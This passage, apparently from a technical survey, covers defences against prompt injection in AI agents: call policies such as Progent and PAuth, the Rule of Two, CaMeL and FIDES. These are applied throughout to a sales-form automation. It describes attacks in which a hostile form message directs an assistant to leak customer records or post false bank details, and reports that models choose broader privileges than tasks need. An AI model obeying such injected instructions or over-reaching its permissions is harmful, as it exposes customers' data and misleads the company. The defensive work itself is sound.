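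Models are also poor at limiting themselves. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models that managed their own use of privileges, with 500 carefully crafted attacks on each model in each of two modes. On average, 90.55 percent of attacks succeeded when the model decided step by step, and 79.05 percent when it made a plan first. *FORTIS* (2026) found that models choose broader capabilities than a task needs even when nobody is attacking them, so a call policy can also prevent ordinary mistakes.

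The policy has to be kept where the assistant can't change it, like the control plane for OpenAI's persistent agents. *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (Kunkel and Doosthosseini, 2026) gives the same warning about assistants with access to their own settings.

### Rules for tools and their arguments

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a policy is a list of rules, each for one tool. A rule allows or forbids the tool when its arguments meet certain conditions, such as a particular recipient, a maximum number or a text pattern. Progent checks forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule covers. The model then gets a message explaining the refusal, so it can carry on with the rest of the task.

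In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it has seen any outside text. This works well when the request is specific. But in the paper's main example, a user asks the assistant to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, and the request doesn't show which tools those tasks will require. Progent therefore allows the policy to change during a run and checks each change.

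Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent applies a policy update without approval only if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. It compares the two using an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. For example, if the assistant looks up the user's Slack name and finds that it is "alice", the policy can narrow from "message anyone on Slack" to "message alice" without approval. If a hostile email tricks the policy-writing model into adding a tool for sending email, the solver detects a new permission, and Progent asks for approval.

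A person can give this approval, or the user can choose a setting that accepts or refuses all such requests. Progent can run as a proxy, a program that relays calls between an assistant and its MCP servers, so it works with existing assistants. However, a proxy can't check calls to tools built into the assistant, which in ChatGPT would include the tool for running code.

### Permissions on the data

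Each Progent rule applies to one tool, so two tools that can read the same customer record need separate rules, and somebody may forget one. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the data instead. Each permission combines a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. Resources form a hierarchy, so permission to read a whole year's calendar also covers each month.

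In AC4A, the developer of the connected app supplies a function that works out what permission each call needs. For example, a request for all events in January needs permission to read January. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted from those the call needs, and allows the call only if nothing is left. Users create permissions in a dashboard, where a language model can draft them from a plain description.

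Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this with Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. With the user's permission to read June's events, the assistant could read those but not July's, and it couldn't add an event in June. It could book a flight only if the user had given permission for that flight, and even then it couldn't read the credit card details. The same permissions worked when the assistant used a web browser, because AC4A covered the forbidden parts of each page before the assistant saw it.

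AC4A depends on the developer's function being correct. If the function reports only January for a call that also reads part of February, AC4A won't detect the error. Sharma and Grossman see the need to write and maintain these functions as the biggest practical limitation. AC4A also can't easily express a condition on an amount, such as "pay only if the total is under $200".

### Rules the user confirms at the start

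*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires more input from the user at the start. The model proposes rules based only on the user's request, and the user corrects and confirms them before the first tool call. The rules consist of separate allow and block lists for tools and commands, files, and network addresses. If a call involves something on neither list, ClawGuard asks the user and blocks the call if no answer arrives in time.

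An organization can add base rules that neither the user nor the model can override, such as a ban on reading stored passwords. ClawGuard also replaces recognizable secrets with placeholders and uses a second model to inspect each new skill before its first use. Its test results therefore measure the combined effect of these defences and the call rules.

The employee could confirm the rules when she sets up the form automation. At night, any call the rules did not clearly allow would time out, so a hostile visitor would gain nothing from her absence.

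### Permission derived from the task's wording

Progent, AC4A and ClawGuard can all leave the access tokens unchanged. If somebody then got around the checker, the drive would still accept any search that the employee's token permits. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the check in the connected services. Its method, PAuth, treats the user's task as the permission.

The paper's example is the request "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". An ordinary OAuth scope would let the assistant make transfers from Chase, without fixing the amount or the recipient. PAuth works like this:

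1. The user signs the task, and both banks receive its text.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the task into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts the exact call that the bank should expect. Chase expects a transfer to the user's Citi account for the Citi balance divided by four.
3. Citi returns the balance with a digital signature that ties the number to the request that produced it.
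4. Chase checks the signature and repeats the calculation. If the balance is $400, it accepts a transfer of $100 to Citi. For $101, or for any other recipient, it asks the user.

In the form automation, PAuth would have Netlify sign the visitor's email address, and the drive would accept a customer search for that address only. The post to the team's chat is harder to control because the model composes the summary, so the chat service can't calculate what the text should be. PAuth sends such calls to the user for approval, but she isn't there to give it in an unattended run.

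PAuth also shares the task with every service involved. Netlify would learn that the company looks up its visitors in customer records and posts the results to a chat. An ordinary event subscription doesn't reveal this to Netlify.

### What the tests measured

The four evaluations differ too much for their results to be ranked. Three of them use some form of AgentDojo, which simulates office, bank, travel and Slack environments. Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers ten other kinds of assistant. ClawGuard's figures in the table are averages over five models.

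| System | Who writes the policy | Test | Attacks | Ordinary tasks | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model; a person or a setting decides on new permissions | AgentDojo and ASB | Success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% and from 70.3% to 3.9% | Completion stayed about the same | 6% of policy changes needed approval |
| AC4A | The user, with optional drafts from a model | Demonstrations | No rate measured | No rate measured | Developers must maintain a function for each app |
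| ClawGuard | A model, with the user's confirmation | Six benchmarks | Success fell from 34.3% to 8.3% for hostile skills, and from 37.9% to 10.5% on one test of hostile MCP tools | No loss, according to the paper | No significant increase in model use, according to the paper |
| PAuth | A model at each service, from the user's task | 100 tasks and 634 wrong calls | All 634 calls stopped | 100 of 100 clearly worded tasks ran without a prompt; 71 of 100 did in their original wording | $0.002 to $0.038 per task |

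Progent's result on AgentDojo is impressive because Shi and colleagues had it accept every request for new permissions, to imitate a careless user. When they turned policy changes off, attacks still succeeded only 2.5 percent of the time. No attacks succeeded when a careful person reviewed the policies. Hostile text written to make the policy-writing model allow more tools raised the attack success rate only slightly.

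Most of these tests used GPT-4o, an old model that attackers can easily mislead. A policy also helped models that were harder to mislead, reducing successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8 to 0.5 percent. The form automation needs a policy that both blocks harmful actions and keeps the assistant away from private records. The 1.0 percent in the AgentDojo tests is better evidence of the first than of the second, because Progent allowed non-sensitive read-only tools from the start.

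The ClawGuard tests most relevant to the form automation are those with hostile text in web pages and documents. All five models resisted at least 92 percent of these attacks without ClawGuard and at least 99 percent with it. Zhao and colleagues automatically refused every approval request during these tests, as would happen in an unattended run. However, they used attacks from existing collections, and an attacker who adapts to the defence may succeed more often.

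For PAuth's perfect score, Sharma and colleagues sent wrong calls directly to the services, for example with a changed amount or recipient, and checked whether each service detected the error. They did not try to mislead a model. This tests the checker well, but it doesn't show how much harm an attacker could do with calls that the task permits. The cost in the table also applies to each service separately. If every form submission counted as a new task, each inquiry could cost Netlify, the drive and the chat service up to about 11 cents in total.

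### A policy for the form automation

The form automation needs only two kinds of call. With invented tool names, its policy could look like this:

```
allow  customers.find   when  address == event.visitorEmail
                        and   address is one complete email address

allow  chat.post        when  channel == "sales-inquiries"
                        and   text contains no links

block  everything else
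```

The employee writes this once. At the start of each run, the platform's software copies the visitor's address from the event payload into the first rule, so the model cannot affect which address the rule contains.

A visitor can type anything into the email field, so without the second condition, an entry such as "gmail.com" might match hundreds of customers. The search tool must also look only in the customer records, because an ordinary drive search for the address could return contracts and complaints that mention it. The ban on links prevents leaks through link previews.

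Suppose a visitor's message tells the assistant to collect the whole customer list and publish it on the company's website. Even if the model follows this instruction, the checker blocks the search because its argument is not the visitor's address. It also blocks the publishing call because the policy doesn't include Netlify's publishing tool. The visitor gets no customer data, though the sales team may receive an odd summary or none at all.

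The message could still get the model to post a false report of a customer's new bank details in the sales channel, without a link. That call would satisfy every condition, and the checker can't detect that the report is false. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that need only the permissions the task requires, and attacks on the text an assistant writes. A visitor can also still trigger a lookup of another customer.

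A narrower tool would leave less room for a false report. If the chat tool accepted only a submission number and a category from a fixed list, such as "pricing question", the model couldn't invent new bank details. But the employee would then have to open the submission to read it, losing most of the benefit of a summary.

A company could build a small private plugin with two tools without waiting for platforms to adopt one of these systems. The first tool would take a submission number, get the visitor's address directly from Netlify and return the matching customer record. The second would post to the sales channel and have no argument for choosing a different channel. The company's server would enforce the policy, and the model would have no way to request a different kind of search. This protects the company only if the general drive and chat plugins are unavailable during the run.

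### When the policy is wrong

A checker enforces a bad policy as reliably as a good one. As *ToolGuardian* (2026) puts it, "determinism is not the same as correctness". A model writing the policy may make mistakes, and a user writing it may allow too much in order to avoid interruptions.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports how often a model made mistakes when it wrote each policy in a single attempt. Of the policies that should have denied something, 62.5 percent were wrong, and of those that needed a condition about ownership, 60 percent lacked it. For instance, a policy for "the assigned nurse" could give access to every nurse. Such a policy is valid code, so a syntax check doesn't catch the problem. The researchers used this single-attempt method as a baseline for their own, more careful one, so the figures probably show models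 at less than their best.

In the form automation, a missing prohibition would do little harm, because the policy blocks everything it doesn't allow. Leaving out an ownership condition would be serious, because "find the record that belongs to this visitor" would become "find customer records", and a hostile message could then request all of them.

Users may not be better at choosing permissions. An employee in a hurry might allow access to the whole customer folder because that setting never causes an error. Sharma and Grossman leave open what counts as a good permission, and AC4A only enforces the permissions it receives. In its YOLO mode, a model grants whatever permission a blocked call needed. Sharma and Grossman recommend this mode only for experiments or where a log is enough.

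The researchers have several answers to the objection:

- **Write the policy before reading outside text.** In Progent, an attacker can't influence the first policy and can't silently add permissions to it later. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could still loosen a policy when Progent updates it, but it appears to describe a version without the solver. The solver detects any loosening, though someone still has to refuse it.
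- **Block by default.** According to Sharma and colleagues, a translation mistake in PAuth will usually block a legitimate call. To let an attack through, the mistake would have to match the attacker's recipient and amount by chance. This is convincing for wrong values but less so for missing conditions. If the model left out "only if the balance is over $1,000", Chase could accept the payment when it shouldn't.
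- **Have a person review it.** ClawGuard's users confirm one set of rules instead of dozens of calls, so they have more reason to read carefully. They must still notice what is absent, which is harder than spotting a dangerous command.
- **Check the policy before using it.** In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts rules from tool descriptions, records of normal runs and past attacks that succeeded. A solver then tests the whole set against fixed security requirements. This proves that the policy meets those requirements, but somebody still has to choose the right ones.

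These answers make errors less likely or less harmful, but each still requires someone who understands the task. For the form automation, that person has only two rules to read.

### Why a fixed purpose helps

A general assistant is hard to restrict because its next task could be almost anything. Shi and colleagues point out that a policy loose enough to allow every task won't stop attacks, and a policy written for one task is too strict for others. The form automation has only one task, so a strict policy doesn't interfere with it.

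Progent's results support this. The policies it generated at the start and never changed stopped most attacks, which the paper attributes to the many test tasks with clearly defined goals. The form automation's goal is at least as clear. If a run unexpectedly needs another permission, the platform can refuse it. Refusing all new permissions was the safest of the fully automatic settings in Progent's tests, and if a refusal is wrong, the sales team misses one summary.

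PAuth's results also support using a fixed task. The 29 original tasks that couldn't run without a prompt left some detail open. One was to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels", and the clearer version named two channels. In open conversation, someone has to clear up such details for each new request, but with a fixed task the employee can do this once and reuse the wording for thousands of inquiries.

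In *SafeCoEvo*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence against leaving a policy unchanged after it is written. They ran an assistant through 1,024 tasks, either with fixed safety rules or with rules that the system revised after every task. Compared with the fixed rules, the revised rules reduced unsafe outcomes from 28.42 to 17.97 percent and raised the share of completed tasks from 43.75 to 75.20 percent.

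But the rules in that study included general safety advice and stored experience as well as permissions, and the tasks varied widely. After each task, the system also received the benchmark's judgment of whether the outcome was safe. A sales team has one repeated task and no such feedback. The study is therefore a strong reason to keep revising a general assistant's rules, but a much weaker reason to keep revising the rules of an automation that makes only two kinds of call.

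Even a narrow policy needs occasional review, because a mistake in it affects every run until somebody notices, and because connected apps change. If the drive's developer renames the search tool, the checker will block it and the summaries will stop, which the team should soon notice. If the developer adds abilities to the tool without renaming it, the policy will still allow it.

An event-triggered automation can still be broad. "Deal with every email I receive" could require nearly any tool, so its policy would have to be almost as broad as one for open conversation. The company could instead create separate automations for invoices, appointments and sales inquiries, each with its own short policy.

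## Limiting where untrusted text and private data may flow

A hostile message can do the most damage when the assistant that reads it also has private data and a way to send or change things. A call policy checks one call at a time, so it can allow several calls that look harmless but together leak a customer record. Two published rules instead apply to the combination of untrusted text, private data and the ability to act. Several research systems enforce limits on that combination by tracking where each piece of data came from.

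### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, which includes any text or image an attacker can get in front of the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

Willison's advice to people who combine tools from different companies is to avoid having all three at once.

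Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. It also borrows from a rule for programmers who work on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser. According to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, their code may combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version names three properties of an AI agent:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
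- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent may have no more than two of these within one session. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check must supervise the agent. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
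|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Theft of private data | Theft and unwanted changes |
| What needs protection | Private data | Private data and sensitive systems |
| Risky output | A channel that could carry data to an attacker | Any external communication or change of state |
| If a task needs all three | Avoid the combination | Supervise the agent |

The form automation, as the employee first set it up, has all three properties under both rules. It reads strangers' messages and customer records, and it can send data out through link previews or Netlify's publishing tool.

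If the company removes the publishing tool, forbids links, and limits posts to a channel that only the sales team can read, the automation no longer has the lethal trifecta, because an outsider can't receive the data. The Rule of Two, read literally, still forbids it from running unsupervised, since a post changes what is in the chat. But in one of its own examples, Meta accepts an email assistant that reads both strangers' messages and a private inbox, provided it can send mail only to trusted recipients. By that standard, the restricted form automation would pass.

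A false report that a customer has new bank details would pass too. Meta says the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's response, which it counts as a less serious outcome of prompt injection. That seems to understate the harm of a report that could lead the company to pay a refund into a criminal's account.

### Objections to the Rule of Two

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because the lethal trifecta covers only data theft, while prompt injection can also make an agent delete or alter things. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe". An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even if it has no access to private data.

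Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes any sensitive system. An agent without B could therefore change only things that don't matter much, such as those inside a sandbox. Meta also changed the label on the diagram from "safe" to "lower risk". The reply answers the objection, but the rule then depends on someone correctly identifying every sensitive system. A company might not count its team chat as sensitive until a false post there had cost it money.

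Meta's wording also leaves open whether saving text to an assistant's memory counts as changing state. Saving to memory should count, because Radware's ZombieAgent attack used memory to carry hostile instructions into later chats.

The supervision that the rule requires is a more serious problem for event-triggered automations. Meta acknowledges that the rule fits background processes badly, because asking a person to approve each step is disruptive or ineffective there. It hopes that oversight agents, which are models that check other models, will eventually provide this supervision. An unattended run that needs all three properties therefore has to rely on such a check or give one up.

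Willison (2026) considers external communication the easiest capability to remove without making an assistant much less useful. But a route may stay open by mistake. Claude's web tool could not open addresses that Claude had made up, yet in July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer, letter by letter, by following nested links.

It is also an open question whether recent models still need such rules. None of Trajectory Labs' 720 attacks on Claude Code's auto mode succeeded, and an Anthropic employee then suggested "defeating the lethal trifecta" as a title for the results. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that auto mode could stop a coding agent from running a malicious software package it had fetched on a project's instructions. The tests also involved coding rather than customer inquiries, so a sales team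 has little reason to drop the rule yet.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues, who also created AgentDojo, published a system called CaMeL in 2025. It develops Willison's "dual LLM" pattern from 2023, which separates the model that makes decisions from the model that reads untrusted text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) outlines how it works:

1. A privileged model turns the user's trusted request into a plan.
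2. A quarantined model processes untrusted text. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those origins against a security policy.

For the form automation, the privileged model would plan from the employee's instruction alone: get the submission, find the customer, write a summary and post it. A visitor can't add a step, because the plan already exists when the quarantined model reads the visitor's message. The message might still cause that model to return a wrong value, such as a different recipient. The interpreter would record that the value came from the form, and the policy could forbid using it as a recipient.

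This protection holds only if the user's request is honest, the policy is right and the interpreter tracks every flow. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) finds a weakness in the tracking. The interpreter's language resembles Python and inherits features that prevent strong guarantees about information flow, such as errors that can change what a program does next. For example, if the plan stopped with an error only for customers with unpaid bills, a missing post would reveal who had not paid. The paper recommends a purpose-built language that would let software check the flows more thoroughly.

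*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL as blocking nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. However, CaMeL takes longer to run. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that systems that replace data with trackable variables add substantial running time, which limits their use where people need quick answers. The delay matters less for the form automation, since nobody is waiting for a summary.

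### FIDES: labels on every piece of data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a system from Microsoft. Information-flow control means labelling data by source and sensitivity and enforcing rules on where labelled data may go. FIDES uses two labels:

- **Integrity** is either trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted.
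- **Confidentiality** is the set of people who may read the data. If a text combines data *x* and *y*, only people who may read both may read the result:

readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

In the form automation, the labels would look like this:

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's instruction | Trusted | Anyone |
| The visitor's message | Untrusted | The sales team and the visitor |
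| The customer record that the search returns | Untrusted | The sales team |
| The summary | Untrusted | The sales team |

FIDES labels the customer record untrusted, even though the company wrote it, because a tool's result gets the combined labels of the data and the tool's inputs. Here, an untrusted email address determined which record came back.

Before a tool call takes effect, FIDES can check two rules. One allows a consequential action only if trusted data led to it. The other allows a call to send data only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data. If *R* is the set of people in the channel and *S* is the set of permitted readers, the condition is:

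*R* ⊆ *S*

The summary may go to the sales channel, because all the channel's members belong to the sales team, but not to an outside email address. If a contractor without access to the customer records joins the channel, the check fails and FIDES blocks the post. The drive's own access controls could not block it.

If applied strictly, the integrity rule would block every post because the summary contains untrusted text. FIDES can therefore set a separate requirement for each part of a call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states the general rule that the tool and each argument have their own permitted level, and a call is allowed only if all of them are within their limits. Here, the decision to post and the choice of channel must be trusted, but the text of the post can be untrusted.

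#### How the main model avoids the message

The decision to post can stay trusted only if the model that makes it doesn't read the visitor's words. FIDES arranges this with variables, which are named placeholders for stored data:

1. The Netlify tool returns the submission. FIDES stores the visitor's text in variables and shows the main model only their names.
2. The main model requests a customer search and gives the name of the address variable. Software inserts the actual address.
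3. FIDES stores the untrusted result of the search in another variable.
4. The main model asks an isolated model, which has no tools, to summarize the stored message and record. The summary goes into a new variable.
5. The main model requests a post with that variable as its text. Software checks the labels, inserts the summary and sends it.

FIDES hides a result only if reading it would change the label of the conversation so far. The main model can still read trusted details, such as the time of the submission.

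#### What the labels guarantee

Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, a property that stops private data from moving directly to where the wrong people can read it. It doesn't cover what someone can infer from the assistant's choices. For example, if the automation posts about existing customers in one channel and about strangers in another, someone who sees only which channel has a new post can tell whether the visitor is a customer. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that the guarantee is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, because a program can then leak data efficiently through its choices. Costa and colleagues consider a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would essentially forbid publicly visible actions after the assistant had read anything private.

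The guarantee also depends on correct labels. The label on a private channel doesn't account for link previews, so the policy must still forbid links. FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it doesn't protect against a plugin whose description contains hostile instructions.

#### What FIDES cost in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, mostly with GPT-4o. The completion rates below are simple averages of their results in the four simulated environments.

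| Assistant | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, no label checks | 152 | 84% |
| Basic, with label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 50% |

The paper mainly compares the two assistants with label checks, and FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the other. A company without such checks would care more about the drop in completed tasks from 84 to 50 percent. Some of that drop was intentional, since the policy forbids certain tasks, but GPT-4o also mixed up variables and called tools it didn't need. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead grew to 16 points. In the travel environment, it completed 68 percent of tasks instead of 41 percent. Both models are old, so a current one would probably lose fewer tasks.

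The zeros in the table also depend on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's own scoring still counted 3 successful attacks against FIDES. Costa and colleagues checked such cases by hand and excluded attacks that the policy had blocked, actions that it allowed, and attacks that only altered text, for example by producing a false report about bank details.

FIDES also needs extra model calls, which take time and use tokens, the units of text AI companies usually charge for. Costa and colleagues had not yet tried to make the system efficient.

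### IsolateGPT: keeping plugins apart

CaMeL and FIDES protect an assistant from hostile data, but a plugin itself can be dishonest. IsolateGPT addresses this problem by separating the plugins. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, include several of the researchers who studied the security of ChatGPT's first plugins. Their system works as follows:

1. The user's request goes to a hub, a trusted program that knows which plugins are available.
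2. The hub passes the request to a spoke, which is an isolated environment with one plugin, its own instance of the language model and the context needed for the task.
3. If that plugin needs another one, its spoke sends a request in a fixed format to the hub.
4. With the user's permission, the hub passes the request to the other spoke and returns the answer.

In one of the paper's examples, two ride-sharing plugins in an ordinary assistant write to the same model, so one could instruct it to inflate the other's fares. IsolateGPT gives each plugin a separate model. With that separation, a dishonest plugin for tidying up phone numbers in the form automation couldn't cause a search of the drive, because its model would have no access to it.

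The system guarantees that plugins can affect each other only through the hub, provided that the platform and the hub can be trusted and the user makes sensible decisions about permissions. It protected against all the attacks in the researchers' case studies and completed the same benchmark tasks as an ordinary assistant. The added time was under 30 percent for about 76 percent of the requests and higher for the rest.

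During an unattended run, no user is present to approve messages between spokes. The employee could give Netlify's spoke permission in advance to request customer lookups, but an attacker could then use the same permission by sending a hostile form message. IsolateGPT would therefore work best with labels, which would still apply after a message passed through the hub.

### When labels become too strict

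Labels tend to become stricter as a run continues, because each new summary inherits the restrictions of everything that went into it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result "label explosion", where every piece of data eventually has every label and the labels stop being useful.

This is a smaller problem for the form automation than for an assistant that works on a project for weeks, because each inquiry starts a new run with a clean history. But if the automation saves its summaries in the drive, it has to save their labels too. Otherwise, a later run might treat a stranger's words as a trusted company document.

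Several papers propose ways to make labels less restrictive:

- **Allow some tools after reading.** In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a helper model may keep calling tools after it has read untrusted text. Its label then records the source, and software blocks calls that require more trusted data. A helper that had read the form could still check a price list, for example, but not change a customer record. The dual LLM pattern would forbid it to use any tool.
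- **Measure the influence.** *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that estimate how much information an output contains about each source. This could prevent label explosion, but an estimate gives less certainty than a fixed rule.
- **Verify the source.** The same paper suggests that a digital signature from a known author could justify a less restrictive label. This would suit technical documentation, but not a message from an unknown visitor.

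Costa and colleagues mention that a document could also be marked as trusted after a classifier finds nothing suspicious in it. They warn that this can weaken the guarantee. The main weakness of classifiers is that they can miss attacks, and a single missed attack would enter the system as trusted data.

### Splitting the form automation into two stages

A company can get much of this protection without labels by dividing the automation into a reading stage and an acting stage. The reading model has no tools and no customer data. It converts the visitor's message into fixed fields, and software rejects anything that doesn't fit them. For Dana Reyes, who has 40 staff and asked about the annual plan, the result might be:

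```json
{
  "topic": "pricing",
  "plan": "annual",
  "staff": 40,
  "wantsCall": false
}
```

The acting stage receives only these fields and a checked email address. It looks up the address in the customer records and posts a message based on a template, such as "Pricing question, annual plan, 40 staff, not yet a customer". Ordinary software can do all of this, and if no model takes part, hostile text can't mislead one at this stage, even if that text is already in a customer record.

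If the form has 8 topics, 4 plans, a staff number from 0 to 9,999 and a yes-or-no field, a visitor can produce 8 × 4 × 10,000 × 2 = 640,000 different results, which is about 19 bits of information. The visitor can lie about the topic or the size of the company, but can't put a sentence about bank details in the form.

FIDES supports the same idea by including the type of an answer in its label. A yes-or-no answer from untrusted text contains at most one bit of information, so a policy may accept it where it would reject a free-form sentence. The AgentDojo tests didn't use this feature because most of the tasks didn't need it, so the results don't show how well it works.

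Under the Rule of Two, the reading stage has only property A. The acting stage has B and C, and it receives none of the visitor's own text except a checked address. Starting a new session wouldn't be enough by itself, because if the reading model passed a free-text summary to another model, the summary could carry a hostile instruction into the new session.

The price of this safety is a less useful post:

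| Version | What a hostile message can still do | What the sales team loses |
|---|---|---|
| One model reads and acts | Anything the tools and policy allow | Nothing |
| An isolated model writes a summary that the main model never reads | Put false statements in the post | Some reliability and speed |
| Fixed fields and a template | Choose misleading values | Tone, detail and unusual requests |

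A journalist's question, a legal threat and a partnership offer might all end up under "other". The team could read those messages directly in Netlify, without an assistant. This is a small loss if most inquiries are about prices and appointments, but the automation saves little time if most are unusual.

The employee probably can't build the split version from ChatGPT's ordinary settings. Willison says that research designs of this kind help developers but not people who combine ready-made tools. The company would need a developer to write a small private plugin or a separate program.

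### When the message has to decide what happens

The original form automation takes the same steps for every visitor. Costa and colleagues call such a task data independent, because the assistant can choose its tool calls without reading the data. They classified only 5 percent of AgentDojo's office tasks as data dependent, meaning that the assistant must read the data to choose its tool calls, compared with 44 percent of the banking tasks and 43 percent of the Slack tasks.

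FIDES can handle some of these tasks by letting the isolated model choose from a short list. For example, a visitor's message could determine whether the automation schedules a meeting, forwards an inquiry or does nothing. The visitor can then influence the choice but can't add an action to the list.

The possible harm, however, depends little on the number of bits. Suppose the employee adds a rule that cancels a subscription when a customer requests it. The isolated model needs to return only a yes or no, but anyone could get a customer's subscription cancelled by typing that customer's address into the form, since a false request can still have valid fields.

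Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Separating instructions from data doesn't help here, because the approval is a fact the assistant needs, not a hidden instruction. A system that ignored all such claims would also ignore true approvals. Their impossibility argument is based on this ambiguity between true and false claims.

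Models are also unreliable when they make such judgments themselves. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that assistants were more vulnerable to requests outside their authority when they had no earlier interactions showing what the user normally permits. Event-triggered runs usually start without that history. When one message contained several requests, permission for one led assistants to carry out another in up to 65 percent of cases. A visitor could exploit this by combining an ordinary question about his order with a request to change the delivery address.

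Labels still help in these tasks because they can show that a decision depends on a stranger's claim. The company can then require an independent check before the automation acts. For example, the customer could log in to confirm a cancellation, and a refund system could look up the approval in the company's own records.
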